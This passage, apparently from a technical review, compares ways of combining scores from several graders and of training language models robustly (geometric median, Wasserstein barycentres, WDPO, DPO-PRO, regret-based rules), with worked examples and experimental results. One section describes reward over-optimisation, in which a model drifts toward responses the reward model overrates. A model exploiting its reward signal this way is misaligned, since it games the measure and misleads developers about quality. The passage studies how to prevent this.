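| Zeros | 0 on every attribute | Within 0.3 of each other at every rate |
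| Inverted | Mirror image of the reference scores | Within 0.3 of each other at every rate |
| Random extremes | Each attribute is 0 or the maximum, at random | 1.45 and 1.18 at a 30% rate on HelpSteer 2 |
| Far off the scale | Reference score plus 10, plus a heavy-tailed random error | 4,951 and 9.2 at a 40% rate on HelpSteer 2 |

The most dramatic figures are the least useful in practice. The geometric median also failed, because an error of 9.2 on a scale from 0 to 4 is worse than a random guess. Rejecting scores outside the scale would work better than either aggregator.

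The result for random extremes is more relevant, because every injected score is one that a grader could legitimately give. The geometric median reduced the error by 19% on the same three graders' outputs. It also did better than taking the median of each attribute separately. A grader who gives 0, 4, 0, 4 and 4 may not stand out on any one attribute, but the five scores taken together are far from the other graders' scores, so the geometric median gives them less influence.

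Acharya and colleagues also use a known bound to show how this protection weakens. If a share α of the graders are corrupt and the rest are all within a distance *r* of the truth, the geometric median is within

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\sqrt{1-2\alpha}}\;r$$

of the truth. The multiplier is 1.1 when 30% are corrupt, 1.3 at 40% and 3.6 at 49%, and there is no bound at one half. *Quadratically Regularized Medians in Metric and Wasserstein Spaces* (2026) likewise points out that a minority of attackers can move the geometric median significantly.

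### Why the median gained so little against zeros

Of the four kinds of error, zeros and inverted scores are the closest to shared bias, because graders who fail on the same answer give the same wrong scores. The median gained least in these cases. Acharya and colleagues say this is because such errors preserve the mean on a bounded scale, but if an answer deserves a 3, replacing some of its scores with zeros lowers the mean.

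A simpler explanation involves the size of the panel. Suppose honest graders are exact, and each of three graders independently has a probability *r* of adding the same error *b*. The mean squared errors are

$$\text{mean: } b^2\Big(\frac r3+\frac{2r^2}{3}\Big)\qquad\text{median: } b^2\,(3r^2-2r^3)$$

The median removes the error when one grader fails but passes on all of it when two fail, while the mean passes on part of it in both cases. As with the consensus estimate, the better aggregator depends on the loss. Squared error penalises full-sized errors more heavily, so the median has the smaller squared error only when the failure rate *r* is below one sixth. Under average absolute error, the median does better whenever *r* is below one half.

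The same set-up allows a small version of the missing test. The table adds a conservative score whose radius is the standard deviation of the panel's three scores. Scores run from 0 to 4, and bad graders are off by 3 points: they either give a 4 to an answer that deserves a 1 or a 0 to an answer that deserves a 3. The entries are root mean squared errors.

| Probability that each grader fails | Mean | Median | Conservative score, bad scores too high | Conservative score, bad scores too low |
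|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 1.29 |
| 30% | 1.20 | 1.39 | 0.62 | 2.12 |
| 50% | 1.73 | 2.12 | 1.15 | 2.59 |

As in the example with ten graders, this radius helps when bad graders overrate answers and hurts when they underrate them. Language models fail in both ways. A model that flatters the writer gives scores near the maximum, and Acharya and colleagues' software records a score of zero when it can't read a model's output. Real graders also make errors of their own, which this calculation leaves out.

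A test on real data would need no new grading, because Acharya and colleagues have released about 28,000 sets of scores from their graders, together with the reference scores. The test should measure decision quality as well as error size, because a conservative score is meant to be low. For example, if the panel's mean is unbiased, subtracting a fixed radius of 0.5 from it adds 0.25 to the mean squared error but leaves the ranking unchanged.

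### Unbiased noise and natural failures

As a control, Acharya and colleagues tested whether the geometric median also helps with ordinary noise. They replaced some of the graders' scores with the reference scores plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. All three aggregators' errors fell as the share of replaced scores rose, presumably because the replacements were more accurate than the graders' scores. The mean did slightly better than the others, as theory predicts for errors that cancel out.

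With no injected errors, the geometric median's error was at most 6.4% higher than the mean's, and the typical difference was 0.9%. Acharya and colleagues therefore recommend the geometric median as a default, comparing the extra error to an insurance premium. That is reasonable if graders sometimes make errors that resemble random extreme scores. The control shows that the benefit disappears when the errors are unbiased, but it doesn't show how often graders make such extreme errors.

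The researchers counted natural failures only when the software couldn't read an output. These made up 0.6% of outputs on average on HelpSteer 2 and 3.4% on HelpSteer 3, although the smallest model failed on 33% of HelpSteer 3 examples. A developer can detect and discard unreadable outputs without a robust aggregator. Subtler failures are harder to count, and the researchers call a large test on naturally occurring failures the most important next step.

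Their data also suggest that graders tend to miss the reference score on the same answers. They recorded whether each grader came close to the reference score on each answer, and found correlations of about 0.45 to 0.53 between graders. By their formula, three graders with a correlation γ are equivalent to 3/(1 + 2γ) independent ones, or about 1.5 here. In line with this, going from one grader to three reduced the error sharply, while adding a fourth made little difference.

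*No-Harm-Jury* (2026) recommends the median for a panel of five language models that score medical answers for harm. In its example, four models give an answer about 0.1 and one gives it 0.6, so the mean is about 0.2 while the median stays at 0.1. The paper also claims that if two of the five graders are unreliable, the median of all five equals the median of the other three, which isn't always true. If the reliable graders give 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and the unreliable ones both give 1, the median is 0.5 instead of 0.3. With two unreliable graders, the median is only guaranteed to stay within the range of the reliable scores.

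The median would also discard the 0.6 score if it came from the only model that detected a dangerous dose, whereas a KL penalty that guards against high harm scores would give it extra weight.

### Averaging whole distributions of scores

Wasserstein distance is also used in methods that average distributions. A Wasserstein barycentre is the distribution with the smallest average squared Wasserstein distance to a given set of distributions. When scores are single numbers, one can compute it by averaging the distributions' lowest scores, then their next lowest, and so on up to the highest. A barycentre involves no opponent or ambiguity set, so testing one doesn't test distributionally robust optimisation. Raban's method for correcting personal rating scales is one of these averaging methods.

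A barycentre is as sensitive to outliers as an ordinary mean. *Quadratically Regularized Medians in Metric and Wasserstein Spaces* shows that a single corrupted distribution can move it arbitrarily far. Cardoso-Perelló and González-Sanz (2026), in *Huber-Wasserstein barycenters for robust distribution-valued data*, reduce this sensitivity by replacing the squared distance with Huber's loss, which has a cutoff *c*. A large cutoff gives the usual barycentre, and a cutoff near zero gives a Wasserstein median. If every distribution is a single score, the Huber-Wasserstein barycentre is Huber's estimator for a panel of graders.

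The method applies Huber's loss to each move of probability mass, whereas earlier researchers applied it to the overall distance between two distributions. This can limit the influence of one distorted part of a distribution while still using the rest. For example, a grader who is reliable on most answers but gives zeros to anything about politics would have a normal-looking distribution with a lump at zero. The method could limit the influence of the lump while learning from the grader's other scores.

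One experiment by Cardoso-Perelló and González-Sanz resembles the problem of biased graders. It uses score distributions for subgroups of a population, some of them biased towards low scores. They chose the cutoff by cross-validation on the contaminated data, then measured how far each centre was from a separate set of distributions.

| Centre | Average distance on the test set |
|---|---|
| Wasserstein mean | 0.138 |
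| Huber version, cutoff 0.06 | 0.1097 |
| Wasserstein median | 0.1099 |

The biased distributions pulled the mean towards them, and the median and the Huber version had about 20% less error than the mean. Those two differed by 0.15% in a single run, which doesn't show that either is better.

The measure also favours a centre near the majority of distributions. The test set contained biased distributions too, and the score excluded the 15% of distributions furthest from the centre. This is reasonable when the biased distributions are a small minority, as they evidently were here, since the median stayed near the clean ones. If most distributions had been biased, a biased centre would have scored better than a clean one, and cross-validation would have picked a cutoff that produced a biased centre.

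### Ranking AI systems from disagreeing annotators

Developers often use graders to rank whole systems, and errors on individual answers matter less if they average out over many. Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, propose an aggregator for this purpose. Like the Dawid-Skene method, it estimates how often each annotator confuses one level of quality with another, then calculates the probability of each level for each answer. The version of Dawid-Skene they compare against then picks the most probable level, while STABLEVAL averages the points for all levels, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being correct, a 30% chance of being partly correct and a 20% chance of being wrong. If these levels are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 points, the answer earns 0.65 points instead of the 1 point it would earn for its most probable level.

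Bonagiri and colleagues judge an aggregator by its stability, meaning how closely a ranking of systems based on a random subset of the annotators agrees with the ranking based on all of them. They argue that majority vote can't be perfectly stable if even one item's label depends on a single vote, because removing that vote could change the label. The argument also requires the systems' scores to be close, a condition they mention in the proof. If one system is right on 900 of 1,000 items and another on 500, changing one label doesn't change their ranking.

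The STABLEVAL paper compares the method with majority vote and Dawid-Skene on simulated annotators and on four sets of human annotations. The human set with the most systems, from MT-Bench, has 6,712 judgements of six language models by 65 people. The paper reports that majority vote's scores and rankings became less reliable as annotators grew more varied or more adversarial, and that STABLEVAL's rankings were more stable. Two of the human datasets contain only two systems each, so their rankings can only stay the same, reverse or tie. In one of these two, each system summarised articles from a different news source, so the effect of the system can't be separated from the effect of the articles.

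Stability is useful, but it doesn't imply accuracy. If every annotator favours confident answers, any subset of annotators will produce much the same biased ranking, so measured stability will be high. An aggregator that ignored the annotators could be perfectly stable. Bonagiri and colleagues prove that STABLEVAL's rankings become stable as the number of items grows, but they assume that their model of the annotators is correct and that the data are enough to identify it.

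Shared bias makes that assumption doubtful. The calculation starts from majority-vote labels and an initial estimate that every annotator is nearly always right, then refines both step by step. Because of this starting point, it treats the majority as right when the labels could have come from either a mostly right crowd or a mostly wrong one. This suits cases where careless or hostile annotators are outnumbered, but it gives no protection when most annotators make the same mistake.

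### Whether the tests go past one half

The median's guarantee ends when half the scores are corrupt, so tests with more than half corrupt are the most relevant to a biased majority. The table gives the largest share of bad scores in each experiment with numerical results, and whether they ever formed a majority.

| Study | Aggregators | Source of scores | Injected error | Largest share | Main result | Past one half? |
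|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Wasserstein method, majority vote | Simulated workers | Independent wrong labels | About 50% of labels | Accuracy of 88.8% and 80.9%, with nine labels per image | On some images, but the errors are independent |
| Acharya and colleagues | Geometric median, mean | Three language models | Random extremes | 50% for each grader | Error of 1.18 and 1.45, at a 30% rate | On half of the answers at the 50% rate |
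| Acharya and colleagues | Geometric median, mean | Three language models | Zeros or inverted scores | 50% for each grader | Errors within 0.3 of each other | On half of the answers at the 50% rate |
| Cardoso-Perelló and González-Sanz | Huber version, median, mean | Subgroup score distributions | Shift towards low scores | A minority | Distance of 0.1097, 0.1099 and 0.138 | No |

In Guo and colleagues' experiment, the correct class can still be the most common choice at a 50% error rate, because the wrong labels can be spread over the nine other classes. Majority vote's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 80.9% as the number of labels grew from one to nine, which shows that many of the errors cancelled out.

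Acharya and colleagues' experiment produces corrupt majorities. When each of three graders fails half the time, two or more fail on half of the answers. When failed graders give zeros, they agree exactly, so the majority on those answers shares a bias. However, the published errors combine these answers with those on which at most one grader failed, so the median's poor results on one group can obscure its good results on the other. The released scores make it possible to separate the answers by number of failed graders, which would show how well each aggregator performs when the majority is biased.

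The mostly wrong crowd that Singer and colleagues simulated is a clearer test beyond one half, and majority vote failed it.

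## Experiments that train language models with Wasserstein robustness

Developers often combine graders' judgements to train a model on them. Training then sets all the model's parameters instead of one number per answer, so the Wasserstein radius can have more effect than it has in a single consensus estimate. A language model's parameters determine how much a change in the data can raise the loss, and robust training can favour parameters for which changes within the radius raise it less.

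### A ball around the comparisons

Xu and colleagues put the ball around complete records of prompt, responses and verdict, and searching such a ball during training is impractical. Their method, Wasserstein DPO (WDPO), replaces the worst case with the ordinary loss plus a penalty:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(z_i;\theta)+\rho\,\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\lVert\nabla_z\ell(z_i;\theta)\rVert^2}$$

Here zᵢ is a record, θ is the model's parameters, and ρ serves as the radius. The gradient ∇ measures how fast the loss on a record changes when the record itself changes slightly. Text is not numerical, so the change must be made to a numerical representation of it. The penalty is large when small changes to the data would raise the loss a lot, which is the weakness an opponent would exploit.

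For the earlier panel of 3, 7, 9, 9 and 9, this substitute is close to the exact worst case. For a single estimate under squared error, the exact worst case was (R + ε)², where R is the root mean square distance of the scores from the estimate. The penalised loss is R² + 2εR, which is lower by ε². With the estimate at the mean and a radius ε of 0.5, the exact worst case is 8.02 and the penalised loss is 7.77.

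For more general losses, Xu and colleagues rely on a theorem that the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* if the radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. A radius that shrinks this way suits sampling error, but their experiments test a lasting shift in what people want, and there they treat ρ as a setting to tune. It ranges from 50 to 100 in one experiment and from 0.005 to 0.01 in another, so it can't naturally be read as a number of points or a share of mistaken verdicts.

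Suppose, for simplicity, that the log-probability of a response is linear in some of its features, up to a constant for each prompt, and that the opponent may alter those features. The gradient for one comparison is then proportional to the product of the probability the model gives to the opposite verdict and the distance between its parameters and the reference model's. WDPO's penalty therefore keeps the model near its starting point, and does so more strongly when the model gives many of the verdicts a low probability, but it doesn't identify which verdicts came from careless graders.

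Xu and colleagues also test KLDPO, which uses a Kullback–Leibler ball. It weights each comparison in proportion to e^(excess loss/τ), where excess loss is the comparison's loss minus the average loss and τ is a setting. At τ = 1, a comparison with a loss 2 above the average gets about 7.4 times the weight of an average one. Once a model has learned the general pattern of preferences, a mislabelled comparison tends to have a high loss, so KLDPO gives it extra weight. The KL penalty on a panel's scores likewise gave extra weight to a lone low score.

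### Tests with shifted preferences

One experiment trains GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write emotional text. Another copy of GPT-2, fitted with a classifier, scores the text for anger and fear, and the reward is a weighted mix of the two scores. The training comparisons weight anger at 10% and fear at 90%, while the tests vary the weight on anger from 0 to 100%. DPO did best near the training mix but got much worse as the weight moved towards anger. WDPO and KLDPO stayed fairly level and eventually did better than DPO as the weight shifted.

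A larger experiment uses ArmoRM, a reward model that scores responses on 19 objectives, such as honesty and verbosity. Xu and colleagues trained a LLaMA model with a billion parameters on comparisons that reflected two objectives at a time, then scored it on five measures, most of which were not used in training. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five measures for each of the three pairs of training objectives.

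These experiments test robustness to preference shift, not to careless or biased grading. The automated grader applies its criteria consistently, and the experimenters change which criteria count. The robust methods performed well under that change.

In a third experiment, Xu and colleagues sampled ten responses to each prompt, used ArmoRM to pick the best and worst, and trained models on those pairs. They then tested the models on six public benchmarks, including IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, and MATH, which tests mathematical problem-solving. The last column is the plain average of all six scores.

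| Model size | Method | IFEval | MATH | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | DPO, stopped early | 48% | 8% | 28% |
| 1 billion | WDPO, ρ = 0.01 | 52% | 9% | 29% |
| 1 billion | KLDPO, τ = 0.05 | 56% | 8% | 29% |
| 3 billion | DPO | 55% | 8% | 33% |
| 3 billion | WDPO, ρ = 0.005 | 62% | 6% | 34% |
| 3 billion | KLDPO, τ = 0.005 | 74% | 19% | 39% |
| 8 billion | DPO | 62% | 3% | 37% |
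| 8 billion | KLDPO, τ = 0.01 | 75% | 22% | 42% |

The Wasserstein version gained about one point on average, nearly all of it from IFEval. The KL version gained more at 3 billion parameters and was the only one Xu and colleagues ran at 8 billion, because their computing resources were limited. Their comparison also leaves out the models before preference training. An 8-billion-parameter model that gets 3% on MATH after DPO has probably lost ability, so KLDPO may have helped partly by preventing that loss. That would be useful, but it would be little evidence of whose judgements the model learned.

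### Learning from reward differences

A pairwise verdict records which response won but not by how much. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* starts from REBEL, a training method that uses the margin. In each round, the current model writes two responses to a prompt and a reward function scores both. REBEL then minimises

$$\Big(\frac1\eta\Big[\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(a_1)}{\pi_t(a_1)}-\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(a_2)}{\pi_t(a_2)}\Big]-\big[r(a_1)-r(a_2)\big]\Big)^2$$

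where πₜ gives the current model's probabilities, π_θ gives the new ones and η sets the size of the step. If the first response earned a reward 2 points higher, the new model should raise the log of its odds against the second by 2η.

The robust version, DRO-REBEL, places a Wasserstein ball around the distribution of records, each containing a prompt, two responses and a reward difference. It uses the same gradient penalty as WDPO. Because the reward difference is a number, a small error in it adds little to the Wasserstein distance and a large error adds more. Wasserstein distance therefore seems better suited to reward differences than to preference labels, which are either right or reversed.

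Yet guarding against errors in the reward differences alone would produce the same model as ordinary training. If R is the root mean square error of the fit and the opponent may alter only the reward differences, the worst case under the 2-Wasserstein distance is (R + ε)², as it was for a single estimate, and the model with the smallest R also minimises this. The gradient penalty adds 2ρR here, which doesn't change the resulting model either. Any benefit has to come from guarding against changes in the prompts and responses.

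Sahu and Wells repeated the emotion and ArmoRM experiments, with 64 and 128 test prompts. Ordinary DPO and REBEL both deteriorated as the emotional mix moved away from the one used in training. Sahu and Wells describe the improvement from WDPO and KLDPO as modest, and found larger gains from the Wasserstein and KL versions of REBEL. A version of REBEL with a chi-squared ball, which also reweights existing records, held up best on the emotion task. The most informative comparison is between REBEL with and without a ball, because REBEL has advantages over DPO that are unrelated to robustness. It gets fresh responses in every round and learns the size of each difference.

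Xu and colleagues proved that WDPO's parameters approach their large-sample values at a rate of *n*^(−1/4), where *n* is the number of comparisons. The rate for ordinary DPO is *n*^(−1/2). At these rates, halving the distance from the large-sample values takes 16 times as much data with WDPO and 4 times as much with DPO. Xu and colleagues did not determine whether robustness itself causes the slower rate or whether a better proof would give a faster one.

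Sahu and Wells show that, at least for DRO-REBEL, the slower rate comes from the earlier proof. That proof bounds the error in the loss, which is of order 1/√*n*, and converts it into an error in the parameters. A loss curve is flat at its minimum, so a small error in the loss allows a much larger error in the parameters, roughly its square root. Sahu and Wells instead bound the error in the slope, where an error of 1/√*n* moves the minimum by only about 1/√*n*. With *d* features, the squared error in the parameters is then of order *d*/*n*, apart from logarithmic terms, as in ordinary training.

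They also point out a gap in the older proof, which establishes convergence for parameters chosen in advance but then applies that result to parameters fitted to the data. Their own sharper result needs extra regularity conditions. They list the faster rate for WDPO among their contributions, but elsewhere say that extending the result to DPO depends on conditions that still need to be verified.

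The sharper rate removes an objection to robust training but does not solve the problem of bias that graders share. The rate describes how fast the method approaches the answer it would reach with unlimited data from the same source. Sahu and Wells assume that errors in the reward differences average to zero for each pair of responses. If graders over-reward confident answers, that assumption fails, and the model will approach the wrong answer at the faster rate.

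### Uncertainty in the verdict only

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* that methods like WDPO are wrong to guard against changes in the prompts and responses as well as in the human verdicts. A developer can see the prompts and responses, controls how they are produced, and can reduce uncertainty about them by collecting more. Human verdicts stay uncertain however many comparisons are collected, because people disagree, make mistakes and change their minds. A ball around whole records also lets the opponent concentrate on prompts that hardly anyone would write, which makes training needlessly cautious. Their method therefore lets the opponent change only the verdicts.

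Their method, DPO-PRO, needs an estimate *q* of the probability that the first response is better. With several graders, *q* can be the share of votes it received. The opponent may replace *q* with any probability *p* that satisfies

$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}\le\rho$$

DPO-PRO uses a chi-squared ball, but for a yes-or-no verdict this differs from a Wasserstein ball only in how the radius is set. The Wasserstein distance here is |*p* − *q*|, the share of flipped verdicts. The chi-squared constraint allows a distance of up to √ρ times the standard deviation of the votes, √(*q*(1 − *q*)). DPO-PRO is therefore equivalent to using a Wasserstein ball whose radius scales with the spread of the votes, as described earlier for numerical scores.

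The opponent always shifts the verdict against the model's current preference, so the worst case has an exact formula and needs no gradient approximation. Kim and colleagues show that the worst-case loss equals the DPO loss plus the radius times the model's confidence in its preference. If the model can fit each comparison freely, its optimal prediction is the vote share moved towards one half by the radius, stopping at one half. With ρ = 0.04, the target is about 61% for a 70% vote and 50% for a 55% vote.

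Such small changes matter in DPO because training magnifies them. The setting β controls how far the model may depart from its reference. With β at 0.1, fitting a vote share of 60% multiplies the odds of the preferred response over the other by (0.6/0.4)^10, or about 58. DPO-PRO with ρ = 0.04 fits a share of 50.2% instead, which multiplies the odds by about 1.1.

Suppose six graders in ten prefer a worse answer because of its confident tone. Ordinary DPO on the vote share would make the model strongly favour that answer. DPO-PRO would leave the model almost neutral between the two answers, but would never make it favour the better one. The model would be just as neutral if the six graders were right, so DPO-PRO protects against a narrow biased majority but also means the model learns little from a narrow correct one.

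The protection also depends on keeping the individual votes. If the developer records only the majority verdict, *q* becomes 1, the radius becomes zero, and DPO-PRO becomes ordinary DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest that developers who still want some robustness set *q* slightly below 1, but this treats a 6–4 vote the same as a unanimous one.

They tested the method on UltraFeedback, with a reward model called Eurus standing in for true preferences, and on a public-health task. To simulate noise, they reversed preferences at a rate α that the training method did not know:

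$$q_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,q^*+\alpha\,(1-q^*)$$

They report that DPO-PRO was more robust to noisy preferences than ordinary DPO and earlier distributionally robust versions. Of these training experiments, this one most closely resembles careless grading. Reversals at a rate below one half pull every preference towards an even split without favouring any kind of answer, so the experiment doesn't test shared bias. If the true preference is 90% and the reversal rate α is 30%, the noisy share is 66%, so the better response still wins.

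For a single comparison of that kind, DPO-PRO with ρ = 0.04 moves the target in the wrong direction, from 66% to about 57%. A developer who knew the noise rate could recover the original 90% exactly. When the rate is unknown, DPO-PRO presumably helps by fitting less of the noise over many comparisons.

### Over-optimisation and the average user

Training against a reward model raises another difficulty, over-optimisation, in which the measured reward rises while true quality falls. A reward model is most reliable on responses like those it was trained on, but training the language model favours any response that earns a high reward, including those the reward model overrates. As the language model changes, its responses become less like the reward model's training data, and the reward model is more likely to misjudge them. This resembles the optimizer's curse, except that training repeats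 the selection thousands of times.

Wang and colleagues treat this as uncertainty about users. Each user has a private reward for every possible response to a prompt, and the developer cares about the average user. The ambiguity set contains all distributions of users' rewards within a distance δ of the reward model's list of rewards, measured as the total change over all the responses.

A language model's expected reward depends only on the mean reward for each response, so this large set of populations can be replaced by the set of their mean rewards. The means can't move further than the average distance that users' rewards move, and the opponent can move them that full distance by shifting every user's rewards in the same way. The possible mean rewards are therefore exactly those within δ of the reward model's.

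Because of this simplification, a response that everyone rates at 5 counts the same as one that half the users rate at 0 and half at 10. The conservative score with a fixed radius ignores disagreement in the same way.

### Worst-case reward and worst-case regret

Suppose the reward model scores three possible responses to a prompt at 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2, and the opponent's budget δ is 0.5. The task is to choose how much probability to give each response.

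Standard robust optimisation maximises the lowest reward the policy might earn. The opponent does most damage by taking the whole budget off the most likely response, so the worst case is

$$\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i-\delta\max_i\pi_i$$

where π gives the probabilities and r̂ the reward model's scores. Only the largest probability matters to the penalty, so the best policy divides its probability evenly among the top *k* responses. Choosing one response gives a worst case of 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5. Two give 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.65, and three give about 0.67 − 0.17 = 0.5. The standard rule therefore splits evenly between the first two, although the reward model prefers one of them.

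Wang and colleagues instead minimise the largest regret, the policy's shortfall from the best policy under the same rewards. The opponent now does most damage by adding the whole budget to one response that the policy uses too little. The largest regret is

$$\delta+\max_i(\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i)-\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i$$

The worst-case regret is smallest when the policy gives 70% probability to the first response and 30% to the second. Adding 0.5 to either response's reward then causes the same regret, 0.21.

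| Probabilities | Reward expected by the reward model | Worst-case reward | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 50%, 50%, 0 (standard rule) | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 70%, 30%, 0 (regret rule) | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.21 |

Both rules put all probability on the first response while the budget δ is below 0.2, the gap between the top two rewards. Just above 0.2, the standard rule jumps to an even split between the top two responses, while the regret rule gradually shifts probability away from the first. With a very large budget, both approach an even split among all three.

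Wang and colleagues prove that if the reward model ranks the responses correctly, the regret rule yields at least as much true reward as the standard rule, even if the reward model's scores are wrong. In the example, if the reward model is exactly right, the regret rule yields a true reward of 0.94 and the standard rule yields 0.90.

A shared bias can violate the condition. Suppose the first response only sounds better and its true reward is 0.5 instead of 1.0, which makes the second response the best. The standard rule then gets 0.65 and the regret rule 0.59, because the regret rule follows the ranking more closely. Both do better than the 0.5 from following the reward model, but remain well below the 0.8 available. Being less pessimistic, which helps when graders get the order right, hurts when most of them share a bias strong enough to reverse it.

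### Turning the rule into a training method

The regret rule works in training as a bonus. At each step, the response with the largest value of r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ gets an extra reward of δ, which favours responses that score well but that the model rarely writes. If the policy starts with all its probability on the first response, that value is 0.5 for the first and 0.8 for the second. The bonus raises the second response's reward from 0.8 to 1.3, and training moves probability towards it. At 70% and 30%, both values equal 0.65, and any further movement would return the bonus to the first response.

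A real prompt has too many possible responses to list. Wang and colleagues build on GRPO, a common training method that samples a group of responses to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Any complete response has a tiny probability, so they rescale the probabilities to add up to 1 within the group. The rescaling relies on the rough assumption that the sampled responses are about equally likely, so the practical method follows the exact rule only loosely.

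They add two refinements. The "soft" version spreads the bonus over the group instead of giving it all to one response, in case the sampled winner is not the true one. The "dynamic" version increases the budget as the model moves away from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. They support increasing the budget with an inequality that bounds the reward model's average error by that divergence plus a term for its errors on the original model's responses.

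### Peak rewards on a held-out evaluator

The experiments train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with half a billion parameters, to answer prompts from a public dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. Responses are at most 128 tokens long. One reward model supplies the training reward, and another scores the results. The table shows each method's highest score from the scoring model, as an improvement over the untrained policy. The main curves average five runs. PPO, an older method than GRPO, trains a second network to predict rewards.

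| Method | Peak held-out reward | Training reward at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Regret rule, soft and dynamic | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Regret rule, bonus to one response | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Five reward models, mean minus variance | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Five reward models, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Standard robust rule | 0.79 | 2.55 |

The standard rule, which guards against the lowest reward, did worst, well below training with no robustness. This fits the claim that the rule is too cautious here. The evidence for using regret itself is weaker than the headline result suggests. The version that follows the exact regret rule most directly reached 1.17, ahead of the standard rule but behind GRPO and PPO. The regret method beats GRPO only with the soft and dynamic refinements, so those account for much of its success. A dynamic budget might have helped the standard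 rule too.

The judging model is a reward model, with no people involved, so a higher score means closer agreement with another automated grader. Wang and colleagues never use it to update the policy directly, but it isn't fully independent of training, because it labelled the 20,000 comparisons on which they fine-tuned the training reward model and they used it to choose settings. They describe trying many settings for the regret rule but mostly single settings for its competitors, which may have favoured their method. Reporting the peak score also assumes that a developer has a trustworthy evaluator for deciding when to stop training.

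The size of the benefit depended on how accurate the training reward model was. In the main experiment, it agreed with the judging model on 85.7% of pairs. A reward model that agreed on only 73.6% led to stronger over-optimisation. With one that agreed on 95.2%, all the methods performed similarly, because there was little error to guard against.

In these experiments, the two rows with five reward models come closest to a comparison of aggregators. Both methods score each response with the same five models, but one trains on the mean and the other on the mean minus the variance, which is the kind of rule a KL ball produces. The penalty for disagreement raised the peak slightly, from 0.94 to 1.00. Comparing either figure with GRPO's 1.27 would be unfair to averaging, because GRPO used a different, larger reward model. All five models learned from comparisons labelled by the same judge, so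 they may share mistakes. The experiments did not include a version trained on the median.

A direct test would need data with several separate votes on each comparison. An experimenter could give six out of ten graders a preference for confident answers, then train one model on the majority verdict, one on the share of votes, and one on the share of votes with a Wasserstein ball around it. Unbiased people would judge the results. For numerical scores, the experimenter could train separate models on each panel's mean, median and conservative score. None of the experiments in this section makes either comparison, because they were designed to test training methods against shifting preferences, random reversals or an imperfect reward model.

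## What studies of real graders show about their errors

In most tests so far, the experimenters chose how often graders failed and in what direction, but a developer with a real panel doesn't know either. The method works best when graders' errors are small on average, a point on the scale means the same to every grader, and most graders don't share a bias. Studies of human raters offer some evidence on each condition, although none was designed to measure a Wasserstein radius.

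### Summaries that are mostly right

Under the usual strict rule, a summary is faithful only if the source document supports every sentence in it. However, most benchmarks record only one human verdict per summary, and Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) suspected in *Averaging Bias* that raters approve a summary when most of its sentences are right. They argue that checking every sentence is hard work, so people rely on an overall impression.

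The test used five language models to judge each sentence as faithful (1) or unfaithful (0), then combined the sentence scores in two ways. The minimum follows the strict rule, while the mean gives partial credit, so one unfaithful sentence in three gives a score of 0.67 instead of 0. If the raters applied the strict rule and the models made no mistakes, the human verdicts would match the minimum perfectly and the mean less well.

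A model's mistakes could reverse this order, because a single false alarm changes the minimum. Zhang and colleagues calculated how many mistakes that would take. On the benchmark AggreFact-Other, a model would have to misjudge 32% of sentences. When they read the sentences themselves, they found that the least accurate model had misjudged 29%. All five models stayed within the limits on all four benchmarks.

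| Benchmark | Sentences per summary | Models for which the mean fits human verdicts better | "Faithful" summaries that all five models flag | Flagged sentences confirmed as errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 3.3 | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 2.1 | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 8.5 | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 3.6 | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

For the last column, the researchers took sentences that all five models had flagged and checked them against the source documents. If the same rates hold for whole summaries, roughly a third of the "faithful" verdicts on AggreFact-Other are wrong. On a scale from 0 to 1, the distance between those verdicts and the correct ones would be about 0.3.

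HaluEval is weaker evidence about raters than its 20,000 examples suggest, because its labels mostly reflect where a summary came from. It pairs published reference summaries with faulty ones written by a language model. Some of the confirmed errors are scraps of website text left in the reference summaries.

The correlations also don't prove that raters average, because a strict but inattentive rater could produce the same pattern. Suppose a rater applies the strict rule to three-sentence summaries, in which each sentence has a 70% chance of being faithful, but overlooks half of the unfaithful sentences. Even if the model judged every sentence correctly, this rater's verdicts would correlate at 0.57 with the minimum and 0.59 with the mean.

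Both explanations make raters too lenient. A second or third rater will often catch what the first one missed if raters overlook errors independently, but extra raters won't help if they all think that mostly right is good enough. A developer could avoid the second problem by asking raters about each sentence and applying the strict rule afterwards. False alarms would then do more harm, because a rater who wrongly flags 5% of good sentences would reject about a third of error-free summaries that are eight sentences long.

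### Checking an answer that one already believes

Graders can also share an error because they have all seen the same answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Confirmation Bias*, a paper on scalable oversight, which is research on how people can check AI systems that have more knowledge than they do.

Recchia and colleagues first reanalysed an experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people who talked to a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. On factual questions, conversations that ended in a correct answer had 4.5 human turns on average, compared with 5.6 for those that ended in a wrong one. Each extra turn was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer. The turns may not have caused the errors, since harder questions probably led to longer conversations. There was no such relationship on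 questions about long stories. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. This strategy stops helping once the model knows everything the people know.

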